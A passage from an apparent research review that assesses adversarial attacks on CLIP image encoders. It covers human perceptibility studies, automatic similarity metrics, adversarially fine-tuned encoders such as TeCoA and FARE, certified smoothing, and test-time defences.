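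AdvPP was the hardest attack to spot. Its raters also took longer and trusted the unaltered photographs less, which suggests that they were unsure about both kinds of picture. The more successful attacks were generally easier to spot, with a rank correlation of 0.83, but Fazlija and colleagues conclude from the same results that an attack's success rate does not correlate with how well it hides its changes. Six attacks are too few to settle the question.

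The raters never said what object they saw, so the study did not test whether people still see the right one. This matters most for ACA, whose results Fazlija and colleagues describe as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals. About 53% of the rated ACA images also fooled four other classifiers that the attack had not targeted. Such shared failures would be expected whether the object had disappeared or was still there but hard to recognise.

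### How close the victim is to CLIP

SCOOTER includes no CLIP models. The attacks target a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet photographs that were adversarially perturbed within a budget of 4/255, so its training resembles TeCoA's more than ordinary CLIP's. One of the four other classifiers, a ViT-B/16, has the same kind of architecture as some CLIP image encoders, but it is an ImageNet classifier and the attacks did not target it directly. It correctly labelled at least 88% of the pictures from each colour attack, but only 35% of ACA's.

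Fazlija and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier trained to resist small changes may force an attacker to make larger ones. Their ratings could therefore overstate how visible an attack on ordinary CLIP has to be. Testing this would require running the same study on images made to attack CLIP.

### GPT-4o as a judge

A SCOOTER study costs about £215 per attack, while having OpenAI's GPT-4o rate the same pictures costs less than $5. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to score pictures on a four-point scale for visual naturalness, physical consistency and the likelihood that the picture was adversarial. Hu and colleagues followed the same protocol. The table gives the range of average scores across pictures made against four CLIP models.

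| Pictures | GPT-4o score |
|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 3.65 |
| Wrinkles, random | 2.47–2.89 |
| Wrinkles, best | 2.29–2.72 |
| Relighting (ITA), random lamps | 2.24–2.56 |
| Relighting (ITA), best lamps | 2.11–2.17 |
| Natural-light attack | 2.07–2.32 |
| Shadow attack | 1.78–2.11 |

Liu and colleagues call ITA's naturalness high, but its score is about 1.5 points below the photographs' score. Hu and colleagues probably reprinted Liu and colleagues' scores along with the accuracies. If so, the lead of wrinkles over relighting comes from comparing two separate scoring runs, and the version of GPT-4o may have changed between them. A single score combining three questions also doesn't show whether people would still give the original label.

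Fazlija and colleagues compared GPT-4o with people, using a different prompt and their own five-point scale. GPT-4o placed 96% of photographs on the "real" side. It placed 89 to 95% of the pictures from the colour attacks and DiffAttack on the "modified" side, but only 61% of ACA's and 29% of AdvPP's. It rated AdvPP's pictures +0.50 on average, whereas people rated them −0.52. GPT-4o is therefore least reliable on some of the pictures that diffusion models produce. If this holds for other prompts, a low score from GPT-4o is fair evidence of a visible change, but a high score is weak evidence that people would see nothing wrong.

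### LPIPS, CLIP similarity and other automatic measures

LPIPS often takes its features from AlexNet, an early image classifier. As *AffectDelta* (2026), a paper on image editing, sets it out, with $\hat f_l$ for the normalised features at layer $l$, which has height $H_l$ and width $W_l$, and $\omega_l$ for learned weights,

$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x, x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \big\|\omega_l \odot \big(\hat f_l(x)_{h,w} - \hat f_l(x')_{h,w}\big)\big\|_2^2 .$$

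LPIPS gives one number for the whole difference between two images. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026), a paper on protecting artists' styles, points out that this can't separate a change of style from a loss of content. A recoloured teapot and a teapot without its spout could have the same LPIPS distance from the original, but only the recoloured one is certain to keep its label. ITA and the wrinkle attack also include LPIPS in their objectives, so a good LPIPS score for their images is partly a result of optimising for it.

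Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 measures, including LPIPS, with people's ratings of individual pictures. For each attack, LPIPS can't have done better than the best measure, whose rank correlation with the ratings was 0.46 for the hue shift, 0.27 for DiffAttack, and between 0.10 and 0.17 for the other four. Noise in the ratings explains some of the weak correlation, because each ACA picture received only about two ratings. But AdvPP's pictures received about ten each, and the best correlation was still only 0.10.

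NCF was the most realistic attack by Fréchet distance, which compares the statistics of two whole sets of pictures, but people found it the least convincing. Fazlija and colleagues take this as evidence against such measures. Set size may explain part of the mismatch, since the distance tends to come out too high for small sets. NCF had about 2,700 successful pictures, while AdvPP, which had the worst distance, had about 240.

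*AffectDelta* treats a higher CLIP similarity, the cosine between CLIP's embeddings of the original and the altered picture, as better preservation of content. When CLIP itself is under attack, a low similarity may only mean that the attack worked, and a high one doesn't show that CLIP still gives the picture the same label. For example, the teapot photo has cosines of 0.28 with the teapot caption and 0.25 with the vase caption. If the two captions have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, rotating the image embedding by 2.7 degrees is enough to make them tie, and the similarity to the original is still 0.999.

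### If nobody is looking

Requiring a picture to look unaltered makes most sense when a person inspects it. If software sorts uploaded photographs and people see only the ones it flags, a picture that CLIP wrongly passes may reach its audience without anyone inspecting it, even if its colours are odd. Liu and colleagues motivate their work with driving and surveillance systems, where unusual light occurs without any attacker. In such cases, whether the picture's original label is still correct matters far more than whether the picture looks unaltered.

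SCOOTER's participants were also more alert than ordinary viewers. The study was advertised as "How good are you at detecting modified images?", its instructions explained common signs of editing, half of the pictures participants rated were attacked, and a leaderboard rewarded correct answers. The instructions also counted social-media filters as modifications, so a rating of "definitely modified" does not mean that the viewer found the picture suspicious.

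This argument is weaker when a change is implausible as well as visible. An orange beach could be the result of a sunset or a filter, but a green face would probably make anyone who does see it look again, and software could flag extreme colours for review. SCOOTER's scale doesn't distinguish plausible changes from implausible ones. A study could do so by asking people what the picture shows, whether it looks edited, and whether they would be surprised to see it online.

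## Adversarially fine-tuned CLIP outside its training budget

TeCoA and FARE train CLIP's image encoder to resist small pixel changes. During training, the attacker may change each pixel value by at most 1/255 to 4/255. The encoders' accuracy within that limit is the baseline for measuring how much accuracy they lose under larger or different changes.

### Inside the budget

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, retrained models with TeCoA, FARE and later methods under the same conditions. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with a budget of 1/255. They then attacked each model on 15 other datasets with 100-step PGD, using the same budget. They also tested some models with AutoAttack, a standard battery of stronger attacks. The table gives the average accuracy over the 15 datasets, in percent.

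| Fine-tuning method | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unattacked images only | 52.7 | 6.6 | not tested |
| TeCoA | 43.1 | 26.0 | 23.6 |
| FARE | 58.7 | 17.9 | not tested |
| PMG-AFT | 37.4 | 27.5 | 26.7 |
| TGA-ZSR | 54.6 | 31.5 | 28.9 |
| SAFT-L | 55.3 | 35.4 | 30.1 |

Adversarial fine-tuning improves robustness to the attack used in training. Under PGD, the model trained only on unattacked images kept about an eighth of its correct answers, whereas FARE kept about 30% and TeCoA about 60%. FARE is less robust than TeCoA but more accurate on unaltered photographs.

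PCAM, a dataset of tissue slides in two classes, exaggerates TeCoA's lead over FARE. Guessing scores 50% on it, and TeCoA scored 52.3% without an attack, so it could barely tell the classes apart. Under PGD, TeCoA scored 45.6% and FARE scored 10.2%. This gap accounts for 2.4 of the 8.1 points between the two methods.

TGA-ZSR adds text-guided attention to the training, and SAFT is Zhang and colleagues' own method. They noticed that an attack against the caption "A photo of a {label}." often fails to lower the image's similarity to other descriptions of the same class. On pictures of six animal classes, the attack always lowered similarity to the caption, but it lowered similarity to richer descriptions written by a language model for only 64.8% of pictures. SAFT-L therefore trains against the average of five such descriptions per class, still with a pixel budget of 1/255. It beats TGA-ZSR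 by 3.9 points under PGD and 1.2 under AutoAttack.

### Larger pixel budgets

Some protection persists beyond the training budget. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested FARE encoders trained at 4/255 as filters that detect unsafe images by comparing each image with others in a collection. When an attacker with a budget of 8/255 tried to make unsafe images pass as safe, the FARE filter was still right 75% of the time, while every competing filter fell below 40%. However, this task only requires separating safe images from unsafe ones, which is easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 captions.

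Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, tested perturbations of up to 64/255, a quarter of the full pixel range. Their attack pulls a photograph's embedding towards the caption of a wrong class and away from the caption of the true one. Researchers usually judge such an attack by its alignment, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the attacked image and the target caption. But the attacked encoder computes this score, so it can rise even if no other model would recognize the target in the image.

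Yang and Zhou therefore also measured recovery, using a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, which took no part in the attack. With $z_c$ for its score for class $c$, its preference for the target class $a$ over the average of the other classes is

$$m_a(x) = z_a(x) - \log\Big(\underset{c \neq a}{\mathrm{mean}}\; e^{z_c(x)}\Big).$$

Recovery is the amount by which the attack raises this preference, minus the average rise for 16 randomly chosen other classes:

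$$S_a = \big[m_a(x') - m_a(x)\big] - \underset{a'}{\mathrm{mean}}\big[m_{a'}(x') - m_{a'}(x)\big].$$

The subtraction removes changes that help every class alike. The scale's reference level came from blending photographs half and half with real photographs of the target class, and was fixed at 5.37 before the main test. A repeat on other images gave 4.65.

Each figure in the table is an average over 300 pairs of a photograph and a target. All three encoders are ViT-B/32 models.

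| Encoder | Alignment at 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | Recovery at 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| FARE | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 2.44 | 3.40 |
| TeCoA | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 3.16 | 5.24 |

At 4/255, ordinary CLIP's alignment with the target is close to the maximum, but ResNet-50's predictions show hardly any sign of the target at any budget. The fine-tuned encoders move less towards the target, but when they do move, the picture has changed in a way that another classifier recognises. At 64/255, the target was among ResNet-50's top five labels for 29% of the pictures made against TeCoA, 19% of those made against FARE and 1% of those made against ordinary CLIP. Two other fine-tuned encoders behaved like TeCoA, and SigLIP, which has a different training loss, behaved like ordinary CLIP.

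Higher alignment therefore does not always come with higher recovery. Within a fine-tuned encoder, pictures that gained more alignment also tended to gain more recovery, with rank correlations between 0.24 and 0.51, but within ordinary CLIP the correlation was about zero. A stronger attack, PGD with 100 steps, raised ordinary CLIP's alignment at 64/255 from 0.49 to 0.63 but slightly lowered recovery.

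No encoder reached the reference level of 5.37. TeCoA came within 2.4% of it at 64/255 and exceeded the repeated measurement of 4.65, so Yang and Zhou leave that case undecided. This matters for unrestricted attacks because a half-and-half blend of a teapot and a vase shows both objects, so "vase" is hardly a mistake. If a large-budget attack on TeCoA comes close to producing such a blend, some of its successes may come from changing what the picture shows. No person judged the pictures, so the number of such successes is unknown.

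The attack may be unable to use all of its largest budget, 64/255. It takes 20 steps with a learning rate of 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, each step changes a value by roughly 0.01 at most, so the whole attack can change it by only about 51/255. The FARE encoder's training budget is also uncertain. It is labeled 4/255, but Yang and Zhou could not confirm this, and the same release includes a version trained at 1/255.

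They report no robust accuracy, although their attack must have calculated something close to it. After every step, the attack checks whether the encoder still predicts the true label, and while it does, the attack pushes harder against the true caption. The results of the final check at each budget would show how quickly the accuracy of TeCoA and FARE falls beyond 4/255. The alignment scores can't show this because cosine similarities from different encoders have different scales.

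### Other distances and visible patches

Both methods train only against L-infinity changes. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) tested encoders trained at 2/255 against three kinds of change. Their attack applies a single change, called a universal pattern, to every picture. They optimised the patterns on pools of 16, 32 or 64 public CLIP encoders and tested them on encoders outside those pools, so the attacker needs no access to the target encoder.

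The reported figure is the share of its original accuracy that an encoder loses, averaged over eight datasets. For example, an encoder whose accuracy drops from 80% to 20% has lost 75%.

| Pattern | FARE | TeCoA | Nine ordinary encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, at most 12/255 | 13.4% | 6.6% | 75.6% |
| L2, no fixed limit | 58.3% | 27.0% | 89.7% |
| Patch, no fixed limit | 96.2% | 95.8% | 96.0% |

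The figures for ordinary encoders come from the largest pool. Huang and colleagues don't say which pool they used for the fine-tuned encoders, but it was almost certainly the same one, because patches from the smaller pools reduced the performance of even ordinary encoders by only 50% and 56%.

In the first row, the fine-tuned encoders lose little accuracy at a budget of 12/255, six times the budget they were trained on. But this attacker had no access to the encoders and had to use the same pattern for every image. An attacker who had the weights and could tailor the change to each image would do more damage.

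The patch results look like a complete failure. On the ten-class dataset STL-10, FARE lost 89.8% of its accuracy. If its original accuracy was 98%, that loss would leave it at 10%, the same as a model that gives every picture the same label. On ImageNet, the 99.9% loss also matches guessing. The average loss of 96% is therefore about the highest these datasets allow, and the encoders seem to respond only to the patch.

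The size of the patch could explain this. The attack learns a mask $m$ that sets how opaque the pattern is at each pixel, and minimises

$$\cos\big(\phi(x'), \phi(x)\big) + \alpha\,\|m\|_1 + \beta\,\big(\mathrm{TV}(m) + \mathrm{TV}(\Delta)\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is the pattern and TV, the total variation, penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The sum $\|m\|_1$ is 50,176 for a patch that covers a whole 224 by 224 picture. Huang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.00003 for the smallest pool, 0.00002 for the middle one and 0.00001 for the largest. Covering the entire picture therefore costs 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 respectively. A mask that is fully opaque everywhere has no total variation, so the smoothing term doesn't discourage it either. If hiding the photograph lowers the cosine by more than 0.5, the best "patch" in the largest pool covers everything.

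Damage to ordinary encoders rose from 56% with the middle pool to 96% with the largest, but the penalty on patch size also fell between those two runs. Huang and colleagues credit the number of encoders, but they changed both settings at once and don't report the patch sizes. If the patches hide the object, people would reject the original label too, and the result doesn't measure robustness. A test that limits the patch to a fixed share of the image, such as a twentieth, would show whether TeCoA and FARE fail on a sticker-sized patch.

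The L2 row has the same problem to a lesser degree. The penalty for the largest pool is 0.015 times the pattern's L2 length, so the longest pattern within the 12/255 budget, at about 18.3, would have a penalty of only 0.27. Huang and colleagues suggest that the encoders fail because they trained only against L-infinity changes, but the L2 patterns may have been larger. Even so, fine-tuning reduced the damage compared with ordinary encoders, and TeCoA lost less than half as much as FARE.

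Croce and colleagues fixed the L2 length of the change at 3. The encoders had to decide which of two pictures was more like a reference picture, with people's choices as the correct answers. The attacker had the encoder's weights and altered the reference. Accuracy fell from 85.1% to 0.1% for ordinary CLIP ViT-B/32, but only from 91.1% to 70.6% for a FARE encoder trained at 4/255 and from 91.0% to 79.7% for a TeCoA encoder. The change is modest, since an L2 length of 3 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 picture alters each value by about two levels, well inside the training budget. The attacker can also concentrate the change on fewer pixels, and the encoders held up fairly well against that too.

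### Photographs that nobody attacked

Jia and colleagues, who tested CLIP on prompt-searched animal pictures, also tested six fine-tuned encoders, four trained with FARE and two with TeCoA. These encoders correctly labelled 34.17% of ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 models had mislabelled. They reached 31.6% on RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs of objects with a misleading handwritten or printed word attached, such as another object's name on a sticker. Ordinary CLIP did better on both sets, and Jia and colleagues report the same for the prompt-searched pictures. They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify CLIP's weaknesses on such images.

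Adversarial fine-tuning also makes CLIP worse on easy photographs, so lower accuracy on hard ones doesn't by itself show that fine-tuning amplifies CLIP's weakness on them. "Amplify" should mean that the fine-tuned model loses a larger share of its correct answers on the hard sets than on ordinary ones. Jia and colleagues are inconsistent about accuracy on the ordinary sets. They call the fine-tuned models' ImageNet accuracy comparable in their introduction, but later write that the robust variants often perform worse on standard benchmarks.

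Zhang and colleagues compared TeCoA with a baseline that had the same fine-tuning on unattacked images, which allows a rough estimate of the accuracy lost by training on attacked ones. On ImageNet's photographs, the baseline scored 44.4% and TeCoA 31.9%, a loss of 28% of the correct answers. If the six encoders of the audit lost the same share on every kind of picture, their score of 34.17% on ImageNet-A would correspond to about 47% for ordinary CLIP. The results would suggest that fine-tuning does special harm on ImageNet-A only if ordinary CLIP scored higher than that. The threshold is probably lower, because four of the six are FARE models, which lose less on unaltered photographs.

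Passing the threshold wouldn't be conclusive either, because a disproportionate loss on ImageNet-A might come from a general blurring of the embeddings rather than from anything specific to adversarial training. CLIP's margin between the right caption and the next-best one is probably small on many of ImageNet-A's photographs, and any disturbance to the encoder changes predictions with small margins first.

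The audit should also compare each fine-tuned encoder with the model it was fine-tuned from. Comparing the average of six fine-tuned encoders with the average of other CLIP models mixes the effect of fine-tuning with the effects of size and architecture.

The training objectives explain why fine-tuning wouldn't help with these photographs. FARE trains the new encoder to copy the original one. A perfect copy would make every mistake that ordinary CLIP makes, including reading the sticker and ignoring the object, and an imperfect copy would add mistakes of its own. TeCoA does train towards the correct caption, but a handwritten word can change pixels by 200 levels, far more than TeCoA's training budget. The audit's heat maps fit this account, showing smoother attention in the fine-tuned encoders than in ordinary CLIP but still some sensitivity to text.

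### Closer agreement with people about similarity

Adversarial fine-tuning can trade accuracy for robustness, but in the similarity task it improved the encoders even without an attack. On NIGHTS, a set of generated pictures that vary in pose, foreground colour, object shape and similar features, CLIP ViT-L/14 matched human judgements 81.7% of the time, a FARE version 87.2% and a TeCoA version 89.1%. On BAPPS, a set of small, distorted image patches, the figures were 65.6%, 73.2% and 74.0%, in the same order. Croce and colleagues found improvements for every encoder design they tried.

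This is good evidence that the embeddings of fine-tuned encoders rank pictures by similarity more as people do, which is useful for finding copies or filtering a dataset. It is weaker evidence about classification, because choosing the more similar of two pictures requires no captions. An encoder can improve at that task while its image embeddings drift away from those of the captions that CLIP uses to classify. The robustness is also uneven. On BAPPS, where guessing would score 50%, an attack within the training budget of 4/255 cut the accuracy of the FARE version of ViT-L/14 to 14.2%, and an L2 attack cut it to 4.9%.

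Croce and colleagues also started from a plain grey image and changed it until its embedding matched that of a chosen photograph. The result looked like the photograph's subject when they used a FARE encoder, but like noise when they used ordinary CLIP. The gradients of a fine-tuned encoder therefore point towards changes that people can recognise, which agrees with ResNet-50's results on the attacked pictures of Yang and Zhou.

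### Colours, light and diffusion models

Attacks that recolour, relight, wrinkle or regenerate a photograph are harder to assess because the evidence is indirect. The relighting, triangle and wrinkle attacks all targeted ordinary CLIP encoders, and none of the TeCoA and FARE evaluations above includes a success rate for attacks that use colour curves, relighting or steered diffusion models.

The closest substitutes for TeCoA and FARE are two ordinary classifiers trained against small pixel changes, the ResNet-50 in Fazlija and colleagues' study and the CIFAR-10 network of Madry and colleagues. The most effective recolouring attack on each made it mislabel about nine in ten of the images it had labelled correctly. Neither TeCoA nor FARE is therefore likely to be safe from colour changes in general, but these results don't show how either would compare with ordinary CLIP.

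If FARE's fine-tuned encoder copies the original well on clean images, as its objective encourages, it should also copy the original's response to a purple lemon and lose at least as many correct answers under random hue changes. The effect of an optimised colour curve is harder to predict, because the attacker follows the encoder's gradients and fine-tuning changes these considerably. Smoother gradients might force the attacker to use stronger colours, or they might make the search easier.

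When the attack uses a diffusion model, adversarially fine-tuning CLIP may mainly affect whether the images' original labels stay correct. Steering a generator from a teapot towards a vase already risks producing an image of a real vase, and a fine-tuned encoder would probably raise that risk because its gradients tend to produce visible features of the target. A high success rate against a fine-tuned encoder would therefore need stricter human checking than the same rate against ordinary CLIP.

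A direct test on colours would take little work. One could run the optimised colour curves on a fine-tuned encoder and on the original it was trained from. Using only photographs that both encoders label correctly would prevent the loss of ordinary accuracy from affecting the comparison. Recording how far the colours moved would show whether the attack at least needs more visible changes to fool the fine-tuned encoder.

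## Certificates and test-time defences outside the budget they assume

Unlike TeCoA and FARE, some defences do not change CLIP's weights. A certificate is a proof that no change below a stated size can alter a particular prediction. A test-time defence corrects the image or its embedding at prediction time. Both usually rely on an assumption about how the attacker changes the pixels, which unrestricted attacks tend to violate.

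### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can give any classifier $f$ a certificate. The smoothed classifier labels many copies of the picture $x$, each with fresh random noise on every pixel value, and returns the most common label:

$$\hat f(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; P_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\delta) = c\big].$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose the copies get the label "teapot" with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up label with probability at most $p_B$. No change with an L2 length below

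$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can then alter the vote. $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, use the simpler form $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which follows if one assumes that all the remaining votes go to the runner-up.

The formula comes from calculating the most votes an attacker can remove by moving the photograph a given distance. Moving it by $r$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $r$. "Teapot" loses the most votes if the boundary between it and the other labels is flat and perpendicular to the movement. In that worst case its share falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $r$ is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

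With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the radius is $0.25 \times (2.326 + 2.326)$, or about 1.16. This is small for an image. Brightening every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by one grey level produces a change with an L2 length of $\sqrt{150{,}528}/255$, or about 1.52, which is outside the radius.

Using more noisy copies increases the radius only slightly. The votes give only an estimate of $p_A$, so the radius has to be calculated from a lower bound on it. If all of 10,000 copies get the same label, the bound is 0.9993 at a 1 in 1,000 risk of error, and the radius is 1.60. With 100,000 copies the radius is 1.91, still less than a brightness change of two grey levels. Covering every pixel attack within 4/255 would take a radius of 6.1, which at this noise level requires that fewer than about 1 in $10^{34}$ copies get a different label.

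The proof doesn't cover images outside the certified radius, but they may still get the same label. CLIP would almost certainly give a photograph the same label if every pixel were one grey level brighter, and the smoothed classifier probably would too. The certificate therefore doesn't show whether a recoloured photograph outside the radius will fool CLIP.

### Smoothing CLIP

Noise of 0.5 is about 127 grey levels, and CLIP was not trained on images this noisy. Choi and colleagues measured the effect with a baseline called CLIP-Smooth, which applies the vote to an otherwise unchanged CLIP ViT-B/32. The table gives average accuracy over eight datasets, in percent. "Attacked" is the accuracy under an attack of the given L2 size, and "certified" is the share of photographs classified correctly with a large enough radius.

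| Method | Attacked, 0.5 | Certified, 0.5 | Attacked, 1.0 | Certified, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 4.0 | – | 1.5 | – |
| CLIP-Smooth | 24.7 | – | 7.4 | – |
| TeCoA | 36.8 | – | 16.1 | – |
| Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser | 53.7 | 44.5 | 45.0 | 31.4 |

Smoothing alone made CLIP more robust, but its accuracy without an attack fell from 70.3% to 51.5% in the set-up for attacks of size 0.5, and to 34.2% in the set-up for size 1.0. The accuracies under attack, 24.7% and 7.4%, are not guarantees, since a stronger attack might lower them. On ImageNet, Choi and colleagues report that CLIP-Smooth's accuracy under attack was 16.8% and 2.2% at the two sizes, while its certified accuracy was only 9.8% and 1.2%.

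Their own method removes the noise from each copy before passing it to CLIP. A diffusion model suits this step because it is trained to remove this kind of noise. Noise of strength $\sigma$ corresponds to the diffusion step at which $\sigma^2 = (1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t$, so for $\sigma = 0.5$ the program picks the step where $\bar\alpha_t = 0.8$. The noise is on the pixels, which rules out latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion. Choi and colleagues instead use the part of a text-to-image generator that enlarges small images, because it is trained to preserve their content.

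That enlarger takes a noisy picture and a blurry, low-resolution version of it. The method supplies the same noisy picture as both inputs and sets the noise level for the low-resolution input 1.8 times too high, which makes the model rely less on that input's fine detail. This false setting raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 from 25.2% to 29.6%. Fine-tuning the denoiser and CLIP on a few generated pictures of each class, without any real photographs, raised it to 34.2%.

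The guarantee still covers only small changes. At a radius of 1.0, 20.6% of ImageNet photographs have a correct and certified label, but an attacker who spreads a change of that size evenly can alter each pixel value by only about two thirds of a grey level. The method also depends on which images the generator can produce. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 11.0% on satellite photographs and 4.3% on photographs of crop diseases.

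### Certificates for a named transformation

The same argument gives a useful guarantee against large changes if the noise goes on the setting of a transformation instead of on the pixels. Take brightness. The smoothed classifier votes over copies $x + b$, where $b$ is a single random number added to every value, with standard deviation $\sigma_b$. An attacker who brightens the picture by $t$ moves the centre of that one-dimensional bell curve by $t$, so the label can't change while

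$$|t| < \sigma_b\, \Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

With $\sigma_b = 0.2$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the limit is 0.47, or about 119 grey levels. A change of that size has an L2 norm of about 180, compared with 1.16 for the pixel certificate. The limit is so much larger because it covers only a single direction in image space.

The proof requires that brightening by $t$ and then by $b$ is equivalent to brightening by $t + b$. This fails once pixel values are clipped at 0 or 255, because clipping loses information. Hue rotations do add up exactly, apart from rounding. If the smoothed classifier voted over all hues equally, no hue rotation could change its answer, but it could no longer use hue to tell a lemon from a lime. This argument about hue is a derivation, and a test on CLIP would be needed to show how much ordinary accuracy remains.

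Li, Weber and colleagues developed certificates of this kind in *TSS* (transformation-specific smoothing, 2021). Rotating an image twice blurs it slightly more than rotating it once by the combined angle, so the angles don't add exactly, and their method bounds the error. *GSmooth* (2022) extends the approach to transformations without a convenient formula by approximating them with a neural network.

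The attacks on CLIP are harder to fit into this scheme. A hue certificate does not cover a change of saturation, so the defender has to know in advance which transformation the attacker will use. Two colour curves applied in turn make a new curve with more bends, which can't be described by adding their 192 settings. Relighting a photograph twice with IC-Light is not the same as relighting it once with different lighting, because the generator redraws the picture each time.

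### Wrong labels with a certificate

A certificate guarantees that a label is stable, but a stable label can be wrong. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a teapot, without limiting the size of the change, until 99% of its noisy copies are labelled "vase". With noise of standard deviation 0.5, the smoothed classifier then returns "vase" with a radius of 1.16, just as it would for a real vase. The certificate is still valid, because it covers only images within that radius of the altered photograph, and the original lies far outside it.

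*Breaking Certified Defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduces the Shadow Attack, which optimises one change over many noisy copies of an image at once so that the wrong label also wins the vote among them. The size of the change is not limited, but penalties keep it smooth, weak in colour and similar across the red, green and blue channels, so it tends to look like uneven shading. The attack is unrelated to the shadow attack on traffic signs that Liu and colleagues used as a baseline for relighting.

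Certified accuracy doesn't reveal this problem because researchers calculate it on unaltered test photographs with known labels. A deployed system receives only the picture, so if it treated a large certified radius as a sign that the picture was genuine, it would accept the attacked teapot as readily as a real vase.

### Counterattacks

Xing and colleagues defend CLIP by attacking the picture again. Their method, test-time counterattacks (TTC), starts from an observation about pixel attacks. They add a little random noise $n$ to a picture and measure how far the embedding moves relative to its length:

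$$\tau = \frac{\|\phi(x+n) - \phi(x)\|}{\|\phi(x)\|}.$$

Random noise shifts CLIP's embeddings of attacked images less than those of ordinary images, which Xing and colleagues call false stability. They explain that the attack has moved the image along the few directions to which CLIP is most sensitive, and random noise has almost no component in those directions.

If $\tau$ is at least 0.2, TTC treats the image as unattacked and returns it with the random noise still on it. Otherwise, it changes the pixels by up to 4/255 to move the embedding as far as possible from its starting point, normally in two steps. It then takes a weighted average of the changes, and with the paper's settings the last step gets 87% of the weight.

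Against PGD at 1/255, the test-time counterattack (TTC) raised CLIP's average accuracy over 16 datasets from 2.7% to 39.2%. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 61.5% to 59.8% on average, but by ten points on ImageNet. At 4/255, TTC with five steps reached 20.6%. The attacker in these tests had CLIP's weights but did not know about the counterattack. Xing and colleagues warn that an attacker who does know can get around test-time defences, and they outline such an attack on TTC.

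The counterattack moves an image away from a wrong answer without information about where the correct label lies. This can work if the attacked image sits just past the decision boundary and the easiest way out leads back across it. An unrestricted attack may also not produce the false stability that the test detects. For instance, a generated image of a bench in a swimming pool misleads CLIP without any use of the model's gradients, so there is little reason to expect the test to flag it.

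### Spectral rectification

Nie and colleagues use frequency to direct their defence, contrastive spectral rectification (CSR). Frequency describes how quickly an image varies from place to place. Low frequencies hold the broad areas of colour and shade, and high frequencies hold edges, fine texture and speckle. They found that 89 to 95% of the energy in the attack gradients of four CLIP encoders lies in the middle and high frequencies. An attack with a small pixel budget is therefore most effective at those frequencies, and blurring should remove much of it.

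CSR makes a blurred copy $x_{\text{low}}$ of the picture and compares the two embeddings. If their cosine is at least 0.85, it leaves the picture alone. If not, it looks for a correction $\delta$ of at most 4/255 that maximises

$$\cos\big(\phi(x+\delta), \phi(x_{\text{low}})\big) - \lambda \cos\big(\phi(x+\delta), \phi(x)\big).$$

This moves the picture towards its blurred copy and away from the suspect embedding. The blurred copy would be a poor substitute for the picture because it lacks the detail that separates similar classes. The algorithm as printed runs three rounds and scores the picture at the start of each, so it never scores the result of the third correction.

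The table compares the two defences on CLIP ViT-B/16 with ImageNet classes, with results given as percentages of all images. The pixel attacks use AutoAttack at 4/255. The patch is a 32 by 32 square in a corner, and the colour attack uses the optimised curves that almost always fooled plain CLIP.

| Condition | CLIP | TTC | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 63.9 | 40.9 | 62.5 |
| Pixel attack away from the true caption | 0.0 | 0.3 | 60.1 |
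| Pixel attack towards a chosen wrong label | 0.0 | 6.2 | 45.0 |
| Corner patch | 0.0 | 30.0 | 57.3 |
| Colour curves | 2.2 | 6.4 | 3.7 |

CSR keeps 92% of its correct answers under the patch attack, although a patch can change pixels by any amount. The patch covers 2% of the picture and leaves the object visible. Its effect depends on fine detail, which blurring largely removes, so the blurred copy still gives a reliable target. A patch made to survive blurring, or placed over the object, would be a harder test.

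The same mechanism explains the colour result. Blurring does not undo a colour curve, so the blurred copy of a recoloured teapot keeps the altered colours. If the copy's embedding is close to that of the attacked picture, CSR passes the picture as ordinary. Otherwise, it corrects the picture towards a copy that is just as misleading. The share of recoloured pictures that passed the 0.85 test would show how often each failure occurred.

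A change of 4/255 can move CLIP to almost any label, so the correction is strong enough, but it has no reliable signal to guide it. Relighting and hue changes should cause the same difficulty because light and hue usually vary over broad areas. Fine wrinkles might give the filter more to remove, but removing it would not restore the shifted outlines.

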